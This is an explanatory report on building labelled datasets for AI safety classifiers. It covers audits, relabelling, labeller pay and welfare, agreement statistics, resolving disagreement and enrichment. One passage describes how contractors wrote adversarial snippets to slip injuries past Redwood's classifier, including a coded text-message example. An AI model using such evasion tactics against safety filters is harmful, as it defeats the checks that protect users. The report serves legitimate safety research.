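F1 combines precision and recall into a single number. If TP is the number of harmful items that the labellers caught, FP the number of harmless items that they marked harmful, and FN the number of harmful items that they missed, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). F1 leaves out the harmless items that the labellers marked correctly, which are the items that inflated accuracy.

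Suppose the auditor agrees that eight of the first ten items are harmful. The auditor also finds eight harmful items among the second ten, of which the labellers caught five and missed three. The labellers correctly marked the remaining two items harmless. TP is then 13, FP is 2 and FN is 3, so F1 is 26/31, or 0.84. A labeller who marked everything harmless would contribute nothing to the first sample and catch nothing in the second, so their F1 would be zero.

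The first sample mainly finds false alarms and the second mainly finds misses. OpenAI calculated a separate figure for each category, so it could tell when labellers had trouble with one, such as harassment, and retrain them on it. Markov and colleagues say the procedure worked much better in practice for rare categories, although they give no figures for the comparison.

Twenty items is a small sample, however. In the example, one more missed item would lower F1 from 0.84 to 0.80, so a team should be slow to judge anyone on a single audit. The procedure also finds misses only among items the model already scores as likely harmful. If both the labellers and the model miss a new coded insult, it won't appear in either sample. The team could find it only by searching a great many items that both had passed.

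### Finding wrong labels in a finished dataset

Audits measure how well labellers are doing, but they fix mistakes only in the few items that an auditor rereads. A dataset may contain thousands of other mistakes. OpenAI searched for these by using models to select which labels to recheck.

Markov and colleagues periodically split the training data in half, trained a separate model on each half, and used each model to score the other half. They flagged every item where the model's prediction disagreed with the existing label. The split matters because a model can memorise a wrong label it was trained on and then reproduce it, whereas its prediction for an unseen item has to come from similar items.

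An auditor then checked a random portion of the flagged items. If more than 30 per cent had the wrong label, OpenAI had all the flagged items labelled again. In a hypothetical dataset of 100,000 items, the two models might flag 2,000. If the auditor checks 200 of these and finds 70 mistakes, or 35 per cent, the team has all 2,000 relabelled and can expect to correct about 700 mistakes. If 1 per cent of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong, relabelling 2,000 randomly chosen items would correct about 20.

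The cut-off depends on how much the team is willing to spend on correcting labels. If the auditor found 50 mistakes in the 200, a rate of 25 per cent, the team would leave the other flagged items alone, even though about 450 of them would probably have wrong labels. A team that cares more about a rare and serious category might reasonably set a lower cut-off for it.

The method works best on scattered mistakes. If every labeller misreads the same rule, both halves contain the mistake, both models learn it, and neither flags it. The models can also flag a correct label because the item is unusual, so a person should check the flagged labels before anyone changes them.

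### One label each, or several

A team with a fixed budget can label many items once or fewer items several times. Suppose it can afford 30,000 labels, and each labeller gets one item in ten wrong at random.

| Plan | Items | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per item | 30,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| Three labels per item, majority decides | 10,000 | 280 | 2.8% |

In the second plan, three people label each of 10,000 examples, and the majority label is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028. The first plan, with one label for each of 30,000 examples, still yields 27,000 correct labels, against 9,720 for the second. The first plan is often better for training, because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out and the classifier sees three times as many different examples. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for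 Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Lin and colleagues (2014) that recommends this approach for training data. Redwood's choice to label most training snippets once fits that advice. Single labels work less well for very rare harms, because examples wrongly labelled harmful can outnumber the real ones.

Test data needs cleaner labels, but a team can often get them without paying for three on every item. Redwood labelled each test item twice and added a third label only when the first two disagreed, so it needed about 200,500 labels instead of 300,100. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler still calls the double labelling "kind of expensive". At a hypothetical $15 an hour and two snippets a minute, it would come to about $25,000 before any vendor's fee. To compare four classifiers,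 Redwood labelled one unfiltered set and used a statistical correction to estimate how each would have performed as a filter. Labelling the filtered output of each classifier would have taken four times as many labels.

A cheaper check is to relabel only the apparent misses, the items that labellers marked harmful and the classifier passed. But this corrects only the labelling mistakes that make the classifier look worse, and it doesn't catch harmful items that both the labellers and the classifier overlooked.

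Recent research on how many labels to collect per test item appears contradictory. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, for the same total number of ratings, rating each document once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. Homan and colleagues found that even five to ten responses per item are too few to compare two models reliably on many common measures, and that collecting as many as 100 per item can be worthwhile on a fixed budget.

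Homan and colleagues got their result by simulation, because no existing dataset has enough labels to test it directly. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of 107,620 comments, each rated by five people on a five-point scale. They then simulated one model whose ratings followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and a second that was slightly worse. They varied the numbers of items and ratings to estimate when a significance test would reliably detect which model was better. They had to assume how people's ratings of a single item are distributed, because five ratings are too few to show it.

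*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for the same person rating many items. Someone who is strict about one comment is likely to be strict about the next, so their ratings are not independent. Modelling this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a public set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. The researchers also found that using separate groups of raters for separate batches adds further variation. A vendor that gives different batches to different teams could therefore create differences in ratings that have nothing to do with the text.

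Collecting many labels per item makes sense when the aim is to capture a range of opinion. Homan and colleagues treat the ratings as having no single right answer, so each additional rater improves the picture of what people think. Redwood wanted everyone to apply one definition, and its labellers agreed on nearly every ordinary snippet, so a hundred labels on each of those would have added almost no information.

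Collecting many labels per item is even less practical when harm is rare. At 100 labels each, Redwood's 200,000 test labels would have covered only 2,000 snippets, and at a base rate of 2.4 per cent, about 48 of them would have contained an injury. That is far too few to measure a miss rate of one in a thousand, even if the team were certain of every label. For a classifier that enforces a written rule, two labels per item, with a third for disagreements, seems a better use of the money. A team that wants to know how the public would judge an offensive joke should plan for dozens of raters.

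### Pay and subcontracting

Robertson was surprised to be paid $100 an hour because he had read that other contractors received $1 to $2. He concluded that the most graphic work pays worst, while open-ended work that only experts can do pays much better. He based this on one job and some press reports, but a well-known case is consistent with it.

In January 2023, Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reported on labellers in Kenya who worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that OpenAI had hired. They earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance, according to The Exchange's summary of the investigation, *How Kenyan workers were exploited to build ChatGTP*. The texts they read included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture.

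Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) notes that OpenAI confirmed Kenyan workers had helped to develop a tool for tagging problematic content. Sama presents itself as an "ethical AI" company and says it has helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. It is unclear whether the Kenyan labels went into the moderation model that Markov and colleagues describe. Either way, the case concerns the same kind of work for the same company, and none of the audit measures above would have detected a problem with it, because a labeller paid $1.32 an hour can still have an excellent F1 score.

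A customer that subcontracts labelling may also not know what its labellers earn. Ziegler and colleagues wrote on a conference checklist that they had no access to hourly wage figures because a third party had handled the labelling. There is no sign that Redwood's labellers were badly paid, but a customer can't judge whether wages are fair without knowing them. A contract could require the vendor to disclose them.

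Workers in richer countries complain about more than low hourly rates. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet branch of the Communications Workers of America produced with the campaign group TechEquity, lists unpaid training time, waiting for work, unclear evaluation and a lack of mental health protection among American data workers. The union is campaigning for these workers, so its report is better evidence that the problems exist than of how common they are.

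How a company pays labellers can also affect the labels. Bianet interviewed a freelance communications expert, under the name Victoria, who had trained a model for a leading AI laboratory through a broker. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task, and workers lost their pay for any task that ran over. Her work was not harm labelling, but a safety labeller on the same terms would have good reason to rush through ambiguous cases, which need the most thought.

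Several legal disputes in 2026 concern how much control platforms have over people they call independent contractors. Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reports on a proposed California class action accusing a company of misclassifying thousands of college students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. In the Mercor cases, plaintiffs also allege that the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients.

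In Europe, the dispute is mainly about privacy. Mediafax's *Compania Scale AI este acuzată de colectarea ilegală a datelor* reports that an Austrian campaign group has accused Scale AI's platform Outlier of installing trackers on workers' devices and subjecting them to repeated biometric checks. The group planned two actions in Austria and one each in France, the Netherlands and Italy. Outlier claims to have more than 900,000 freelancers. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026) also covered the accusations in October. The American and European cases rest on allegations that courts and regulators have yet to examine. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* reports that an older investigation into Facebook's operations in Africa, by Time reporter Billy Perrigo, led to a lawsuit in Kenya and a successful vote to unionise.

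A ruling that labellers are employees would probably raise the price of labels, but it could also make training, paid breaks and counselling easier to provide. Some companies resist directing contractors closely because doing so can support a claim that the contractors are employees. Safety labelling needs a long rulebook, frequent audits and compulsory review sessions, which all involve close direction and so may be hard to combine with contractor status.

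### What labellers know before they start

Labellers can refuse disturbing work only if someone tells them in advance what it contains. Turkopticon, an organisation run by Mechanical Turk workers, told Robertson's group at Stanford about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide without guidance or informed consent. Even with a warning, some workers may feel unable to refuse, because annotation is their main income and the disturbing task may be the best paid on offer.

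Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design labelling tasks involving hate speech, harassment, graphic violence and similar material. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and most had used Prolific or Mechanical Turk. The researchers found no shared standard for when a warning was necessary. One designer assumed that regular internet users were already used to harmful content. Another reviewed the material with colleagues, and together they agreed on how much was acceptable.

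The designers also differed in what they counted as a warning. Some named hate speech and explained why it might distress people, while others used a phrase about sensitive material or added keywords such as "toxicity" without explanation. One let workers leave partway through without harming their record, but those who left lost their pay. This is a weak form of consent because stopping is hardest for the workers who most need the money.

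Some designers kept warnings vague to protect their data. If a warning mentions racism, workers may look for it in every sentence, and those who dislike the subject may not take part. One designer described a specific warning as a last resort for certain studies. Others thought that surprising workers was worse for the data. One noticed more short and vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and suspected that they had paid less attention.

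Neither side had measured the effect. A team could measure it by randomly giving labellers a specific or a general warning and comparing their answers, dropout and distress. The argument for vagueness is also weaker for a safety classifier than for a study of spontaneous reactions. Labellers who apply a written rule have to read a definition of hate speech before they begin, so warning them that the task contains hate speech adds little to what they learn from the instructions.

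Organisations' internal rules had limited force. One designer's company had a department that reviewed every task before launch, but another designer said failing to inform workers would have no consequences. All the academic designers said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules on human subjects. Prolific asks designers whether a task contains explicit or disturbing content, whereas Mechanical Turk gives them fewer options for disclosing it. On one platform, workers who left a task early never reached the feedback form, so the designer did not hear from those most likely to have been upset. Another designer repurposed a survey tool to ask for feedback when workers tried to leave.

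The study shows how such decisions are made, but not how often workers are harmed. The interviewees volunteered and described their own conduct, and 22 of them were in the United States. People who volunteer for a study of risk disclosure may well be more careful than average.

### Which protections are likely to help

Many protective measures change how content is presented. Qian and colleagues list blurring, greyscale images and muted audio. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters saw a text prompt and had to press a button to reveal the generated image, and they could skip any item. This lets raters choose whether to see each image, but if the most sensitive raters skip the most disturbing images, the remaining labels come from people who find such images easier to tolerate.

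These measures help less with text, because a labeller can often recognise a violent image through a blur but has to read a description of abuse to judge it. Fine distinctions, such as OpenAI's between graphic and merely violent content, require careful reading. Warnings, breaks and counselling therefore matter more for text. Qian and colleagues describe resilience training, therapy and employee assistance programmes as effective, but say they are rarely available to crowd workers. Findings from a company with permanent staff and trained counsellors may not apply to somebody who labels 50 items and leaves. One designer in the study provided a helpline number at the end of a task, which gives some support but much less than those programmes.

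Robertson's group also suggests that workers might have more agency if they wrote prompts to elicit bad behaviour from a model instead of sorting harmful content. It seems doubtful that this would protect them, since a person who spends the day writing violent or abusive prompts is still immersed in the material. Qian and colleagues count adversarial testers among the workers at risk.

The surest way to protect labellers is to have them read less of the worst material, because this doesn't depend on how well they cope with it. But this can conflict with methods that improve a dataset. Getting a second and third label on an abusive text exposes two more people to it. Selecting examples that are likely to be harmful saves money, but it also gives labellers more harmful text to read. OpenAI's selection method captured up to 22 times as many harmful samples. Redwood relied on 25 experienced people,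 which was sensible for fictional injuries. With descriptions of child abuse, the same arrangement would expose a few people to most of the material, and a team would have to weigh the consistency of their labels against the case for moving them to other work.

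## Handling disagreement between labellers

When labellers disagree about an item, the team has to decide what the classifier should learn from. It can use the majority label, ask an expert or keep all the labels. The best choice depends on why the labellers disagreed, which the team often can't tell from the labels alone.

### Measuring agreement on rare harms

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. If labellers A and B read the same 1,000 items and each flag 20 as harmful, but only 10 items are flagged by both, their raw agreement is 98%.

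| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 items, or 98 per cent. That sounds excellent, but each of them passed half of what the other flagged.

Cohen's kappa, like Fleiss' kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It compares the observed agreement with the expected agreement, which *Beyond kappa* defines as the rate at which two labellers would match if their answers were unrelated. If each labeller flags 2 per cent of items, by chance they would both flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of them and both pass 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so the expected agreement is 0.9608.

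κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

If each labeller had flagged 500 items, 490 of them the same, they would also have agreed on 98 per cent of items, but kappa would have been 0.96. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa a paradox. It arises when one answer is much more common than the other, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, and this is nearly always the case in harm labelling.

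Some statisticians think kappa corrects too heavily for chance agreement. Two labellers may both pass 970 items because they correctly recognise them as harmless, but kappa can't separate that agreement from luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* makes this objection and adds that kappa's model of chance, which assumes labellers always guess, is unrealistic.

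However, the alternatives to kappa can be too lenient for rare harms. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found that two of them, the AC1-index and the B-statistic, stay very close to raw agreement even when the labellers agree on only one of the two answers. If labellers A and B each flagged 10 of 1,000 items but none in common, raw agreement would be 98 per cent, and those two measures would be almost as high. Kappa would be slightly below zero, which is a better warning that the dataset contains no item both labellers consider harmful.

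A simpler measure is the share of items flagged by one labeller that the other also flagged, which is 50 per cent here. A team can report it beside kappa and the base rate. Kappa tends to fall as harm becomes rarer, even if the labellers are equally careful, so a lower kappa for self-harm than for violence may not mean that labellers find self-harm harder to judge.

### Redwood's doubtful cases

Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.39 per cent of the ordinary test snippets. Injuries were rare, so the labellers would have agreed on most snippets by chance, but kappa corrects for this. If the first label on a snippet was about as likely to be "Yes" as the second, kappa was between 0.91 and 0.92, based on the numbers of disagreements and injuries. The labellers therefore agreed about injuries in ordinary stories much more than chance would explain.

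Labellers disagreed on 10.2 per cent of adversarial snippets, about 26 times as often as on non-adversarial ones. Contractors wrote the adversarial snippets to get an injury past the classifier, and one way to do that is to make the injury hard for anyone to see. In one snippet, John plans to wound a man and promises to text Sara about the weather if he succeeds. The completion is a text that predicts snow. A labeller who remembers the code will see an injury, but another could reasonably answer that the sentence describes only a text message.

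Labellers could mark a training snippet "Unsure". Most snippets had only one label, so a single labeller's "Unsure" became the final label. When several people had labelled a snippet, Ziegler and colleagues gave precedence to Redwood staff and otherwise took the most common answer. They broke ties towards injury, choosing "Yes" over "Unsure" and "Unsure" over "No". When training the classifier, they counted every "Unsure" as an injury.

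| Contractors' labels | Combined label | Used in training as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, No | Yes | Injury |
| Unsure, No | Unsure | Injury |
| Yes, Unsure, No | Yes | Injury |
| Unsure, No, No | No | No injury |

Under these rules, one doubtful labeller outweighs one who is certain that nobody was hurt. This suits a story filter, because the system can discard a harmless sentence and generate another. In a chatbot, a classifier trained under the same rules would learn to block whatever makes a labeller hesitate. The rules also discard information, because the classifier learns to treat an unclear sentence the same way as a clear description of injury.

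After a vendor mix-up removed "Unsure" from the ordinary test set, the researchers also removed it from the adversarial test examples for consistency. Without it, labellers marked many borderline adversarial examples "Yes". Since an attack on the classifier counted only if other contractors confirmed the injury, the missing option probably made the classifiers look somewhat easier to fool than they were.

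The ordinary test set also had doubtful cases. Labellers had marked four snippets as injuries that at least one of Redwood's four classifiers missed, but the researchers considered only one of them clearly injurious. In another, a character tells Logan that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met. Logan may have been hurt or ill, but he could also have been drunk.

More recent projects give labellers other ways to express doubt. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) keeps "uncertain" as an answer to some diagnostic questions, and for the main decision it offers four actions: allow, warn, review and refuse. Two people chose the same action for 85.5 per cent of 27,819 items. The team sent the 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 items on which both people agreed but a model's output differed. Checking those 932 items can reveal mistakes that both labellers made, which a tie-breaking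 vote would miss because it is used only when labellers disagree.

### Mistakes, ambiguity and values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study done largely at Apple, distinguishes three causes of disagreement that need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | A labeller judges the user's message when the task is to judge the chatbot's reply | Better training and checks |
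| Ambiguous policy | A rule bans offensive language without covering quotation for teaching | A clearer rule |
| Different values | Labellers understand the rule but differ about what is harmful | A decision about whose views to include, and how |

A team that mistakes the cause of a disagreement can make things worse. Retraining a labeller who objects to a rule on principle may only teach them to give the expected answer, and the team then stops hearing the objection. If a labeller is clicking without reading, rewriting the rule won't help.

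Disagreements over ambiguous wording can be hard to separate from disagreements over values. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a policy that a chatbot should encourage freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood. The wording is vague, but making it precise would favour some people's idea of freedom over others'. Redwood didn't have this problem when it decided how to label robots, because it cared little which way the decision went.

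### Inferring a labeller's rules from their labels

The obvious way to find the cause is to ask labellers for their reasons. That takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead developed Annotator Policy Models, which infer each labeller's rules from the labels they have already given. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the texts and lists concepts that bear on safety, such as "weaponry". The researchers merge near-duplicates.
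2. An automated system records which concepts are present in each text, without judging whether they are harmful.
3. An algorithm searches for a short set of rules that reproduces one labeller's answers. A rule might be "unsafe if the text mentions substances and ways of consuming drugs".
4. The researchers compare the rules inferred for different labellers, or compare one labeller's rules with those inferred from expert labels.

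Every text counts as safe unless a rule marks it unsafe. The researchers also built a version that gives each concept a weight instead of combining concepts into rules.

The researchers tested whether the method could recover a known difference by telling one copy of a language model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe. The inferred rules correctly showed this difference. On labels from five ordinary language models, the method predicted 71 to 83 per cent of answers, depending on the model, dataset and version, leaving at least a sixth of the decisions unexplained. These tests used labels from models rather than individual people.

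For human labels, Oesterling and colleagues used DICES, a dataset built to preserve disagreement. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes many ratings per conversation and detailed demographic information about the raters. The dataset keeps their votes as distributions, so researchers can see how answers vary by race or ethnicity, age and gender. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes that the raters are demographically balanced and that the questions cover harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. The part the team used contains 43,050 ratings, from 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations.

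Individual raters differed from the expert labels in three ways. Some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even though the chatbot had responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, and a third group objected when it asked follow-up questions about harmful topics. The researchers classify the first as a mistake in doing the task and the other two as policy ambiguity, since the policy didn't clearly cover either kind of reply.

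They also inferred rules for each demographic group from its majority answer. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot answered kindly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to consider this unsafe. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled this unsafe, perhaps because they read it as medical advice, while those with a high school education or less labelled it safe.

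These examples are suggestive, but 350 conversations are few for so many comparisons between groups. Some of the distinctive rules combine three or four conditions and may apply to only a handful of conversations, so a few of these rules could easily have arisen by chance. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes the differences, and they warn against using group results to predict an individual's views.

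The method is better at locating disagreements than at explaining them. A rater who flags every conversation with a racist user may have misread the instructions, or may believe that a friendly answer to a racist is itself harmful. Either explanation would produce the same labels and the same inferred rule. The researchers had to read the instructions and the conversations to decide which was more likely, and they acknowledge that their models show who disagrees about what, "but not why". A team could use the inferred rules to choose a few labellers and ask them about particular conversations, which would take much less work than collecting reasons for every label.

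### What labellers write about images

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked labellers for their reasons. They recruited 637 people on Prolific, spread across 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Each person rated about 50 images for harm to themselves and harm to others, on scales from 0 to 4. Participants could also add comments, and they wrote 5,372 in total.

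The comments show that people often judged more than the task asked. Although the instructions gave priority to the image, some labellers also judged the prompt, and one wrote that the image was harmless but the prompt "definitely" wasn't. Some DICES raters judged the user as well as the chatbot's reply. If this happens in two quite different tasks, a reminder in the instructions may not be enough to prevent it. Separate labels for intent and content, like Berlin and Swanda's, would let labellers record both judgements.

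Image quality affected the answers too. Some labellers interpreted a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others saw a technical flaw. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Twenty-eight people cited violence as a reason the image was harmful, and four found it harmless. Several explained that viewers who hadn't seen the prompt would mistake the paint for blood. The disagreement was partly about what future viewers would know, which the task didn't specify.

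People rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves, but the gap varied between groups.

| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |

Black and White labellers differed by 0.39 points when rating harm to themselves, but by only 0.19 when rating harm to others. If labellers are asked only whether an image is harmful, each has to decide which kind of harm to rate, which could increase or hide differences between groups.

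Wang and colleagues tested whether women gave higher ratings because many of the harmful images showed women. When they removed the 350 pairs with sexual or gender-related content, the difference between men's and women's ratings hardly changed, so depictions of women don't seem to explain it. The study doesn't establish the cause.

The comments are less representative than the ratings. They accompany 16.8 per cent of the ratings, a third of the labellers wrote none, and 90 wrote more than 20 each. The comments are good evidence that labellers use certain kinds of reasoning but poor evidence of how common each kind is.

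### When experts disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using more knowledgeable labellers settles disagreements. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, 90 from each of four language models. They used a detailed five-point scale for each of eight qualities, including likelihood of harm, empathy, and clarity about the chatbot's limits. Before starting, they discussed the scales and practised on other examples in a 90-minute review session.

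The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor, and single ratings scored between 0.087 and 0.295 across the eight qualities. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the highest value to only 0.556.

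The lowest figure was for clarity about the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only when the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Of the 170 responses that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 163 a 2.

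Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was −0.203 on this quality, where zero means chance agreement. The negative value probably reflects the constant gap between strict and lenient raters. Jafari and colleagues interpret it as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but a rater who gives nearly every response the same mark can hardly be ranking responses in the opposite order.

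The psychiatrists also disagreed more on some of the most serious subjects. Their ratings differed from the mean rating by an average of 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for those that might punish behaviour related to ADHD. The highest figure was 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures was statistically significant but small for a five-point scale.

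In interviews, one psychiatrist said they first considered whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a cold but safe reply would drive the user away, and the third emphasised cultural context. The researchers conclude that more discussion wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. They add that longer sessions might measure conformity to the group instead of independent judgement, and that there may be no correct answer to discover.

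This argument is strong if the aim is to learn what psychiatrists think, but weaker if an operator needs labels for a specific policy. The operator could decide that a chatbot must always say it isn't a professional, and all three psychiatrists could apply that rule, including those who think it unnecessary. The experiment's scale for clarity about limits let them either require this statement or not, so ambiguous instructions may partly explain the largest gap. Writing the rule would not end the dispute about values, but it would make the operator, rather than the labellers, responsible for choosing the standard and defending it.

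The study was also small, with only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each rated every response once, so we can't tell how consistent their own ratings would have been if repeated. Some of the low agreement figures may resemble the kappa paradox. One psychiatrist's averages on the two harm scales were above 4.7 out of 5, and the intraclass correlation tends to be low when ratings cluster near one end of a scale. The paper also describes the direction of the harm scales inconsistently, so it is unclear whether that psychiatrist saw more or less danger than the others. The results show that expertise and a review session don't guarantee agreement, but a yes-or-no question about clearly dangerous advice might have produced much more agreement.

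### Turning several labels into one

Suppose ten people label a text and three of them flag it. There are four common ways to use their answers.

| Method | Result for this text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless | A consistent minority always loses |
| Expert ruling | Whatever the expert decides | One person's judgement settles every disputed text |
| Keeping the distribution | 0.3 | Careless and principled answers look the same |
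| Modelling each labeller | A predicted answer for each person | Requires many labels per person |

Majority voting removes scattered mistakes with little effort. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) suggests it can work even when agreement is modest. In that project, people labelled prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, so many were borderline, and kappa was only 0.55. When the researchers changed only the labels, a classifier trained on the combined human labels still outperformed one trained on the dataset's original labels.

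Majority voting fails when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. Suppose one labeller in five recognises a phrase as a coded slur, and the rest see nothing wrong. With three randomly chosen labellers, the majority will flag the phrase about 10 per cent of the time. With nine, it will do so only 2 per cent of the time, so tripling the labelling cost makes the wrong label more likely.

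An expert can correct such errors if they know the phrase. Redwood's auditor settled disagreements this way, which made sense because the task had a written definition and a fairly factual question. Expert rulings are less reliable on questions of values. If one of the psychiatrists had settled disputes about the chatbot's limits, the labels would have depended heavily on which psychiatrist the team hired.

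Developers can train a classifier on the distribution of labels instead of choosing one label for each text. *Bielik Guard* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, was trained on the percentage of people who put a text in each category, so a text flagged by three people in ten had a training target of 0.3. Its developers chose not to report agreement statistics, which they say assume a single correct label. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) similarly uses the votes of three models to grade examples on five levels instead of taking a majority. A score trained on such targets predicts how labellers would split, which is different from the probability that a text breaks a rule.

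Testing Bielik Guard still required yes-or-no answers. The paper counts a text as harmful if at least 60 per cent of people flagged it, but counts the classifier's prediction as harmful from a score of 0.5. If 55 per cent of people flag a text and the classifier predicts exactly 0.55, the test records a false alarm. Using the same cut-off for both would avoid this. When a paper omits agreement statistics, readers also can't tell whether a split reflects different opinions or poor labelling.

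Modelling each labeller separately keeps track of who gave each answer. In jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022), a model predicts how particular labellers would judge a new text, and the operator chooses whose predicted votes to count, which makes the choice of voters explicit. This requires plenty of data about each person. Redwood had enough for its core of 25 labellers, but a crowd project with 50 labels per person may not have enough.

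Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those inferred from the majority. Most demographic groups in DICES had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe and the majority considered safe, so the combined rules would catch harms that a majority vote would miss. But these rules can only make a text more likely to count as unsafe, so they don't help a minority that considers something harmless when the majority objects. Adding every group's objections could therefore worsen the bias that Sap and colleagues found against African American English.

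### One enforceable rule or many judgements

An operator that blocks messages has good reason to want a single rule, because two users who send the same message should get the same result and auditors need a standard to check labels against. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive labelling for content moderation for similar reasons. If a classifier should catch only explicit attacks on sexual minorities, labels based on a loose idea of hate will include implicit attacks, and the classifier will learn the wrong boundary.

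Even with written rules, labellers still have to use judgement. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) also holds that training data for such classifiers should ideally follow a prescriptive approach, but notes that experts can differ even in criminal law, where the rules are especially strict. Röttger and colleagues warned that a single rule can also leave out the views of people outside the majority.

Minority judgements can also help a team enforce its rules. In the coded slur example, the rule was clear and the minority applied it correctly. A team that stored only the majority label would miss the mistake. If it stores every label with an anonymous labeller number, it can look for labellers who repeatedly disagree with the majority about the same kind of text and ask them what they see. Jafari and colleagues also recommend that experts state their approach before they begin, so that later users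 can tell which approach produced which ratings.

One suggestion is to treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour by the system. This is sensible for messages about suicide, where a wrong decision in either direction can hurt someone, but reviewers cost money and can't read everything. For the remaining messages, the operator still has to decide what share of labellers must object before the system blocks a message. A threshold of 50 per cent follows the majority, while 20 per cent lets a fifth of the labellers overrule the rest. The operator could reasonably choose 20 per cent for threats and 50 per cent for crude jokes.

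## Choosing which examples to label

Markov and colleagues found that four in 10,000 prompts in OpenAI's traffic were about self-harm. At that rate, a team would have to label 2.5 million prompts to find 1,000 about self-harm. Labeling two a minute, one person would need about ten years of full-time work. Hateful threats are less than half as common, so finding 1,000 of them would take almost 6 million labels.

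Teams therefore select examples so that harmful ones are more common than in ordinary use, which is called enrichment. Labelers can then find many times more harmful examples with the same effort. Enrichment also determines which kinds of harm the classifier learns about and which harmless texts it learns to distinguish from them.

### Searching by keyword

Redwood's researchers wrote search rules by hand to find violent scenes in their archive of fan fiction. In one example from Ziegler and colleagues, the word "sliced" was a strong sign of an injury if the text also contained a weapon word such as "sword" and no food word such as "bread". When a sentence matched a rule, the researchers kept the three sentences before it as the prompt, deleted the matching sentence and had their language model write a new one, which labellers then judged.

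Injuries were about four times as common in the resulting snippets as in those Redwood later drew without such rules. Without the rules, Redwood would have needed almost 700,000 labels instead of 166,210 to collect the same number of injuries, about 16,600.

The rules selected the scene, and the model wrote the sentence that people labelled. It could have a character stabbed, burned or left unharmed, so the injuries in the training data didn't all involve slicing. But the scenes still came from the kinds of story the researchers thought to search for. A rule about swords will rarely find a scene in which a character catches a fever or falls down the stairs, though both could count as injuries under Redwood's definition. Unless another rule covers such scenes, the classifier will have few examples of them to learn from, however many sword fights people label.

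Any such gaps had little visible effect on ordinary fan fiction. A classifier trained only on the enriched snippets missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries in the unselected test set. However, Redwood used a threshold so strict that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. A chatbot operator couldn't tolerate that many false alarms and would need a looser threshold, so gaps in its training data would probably cause more misses.

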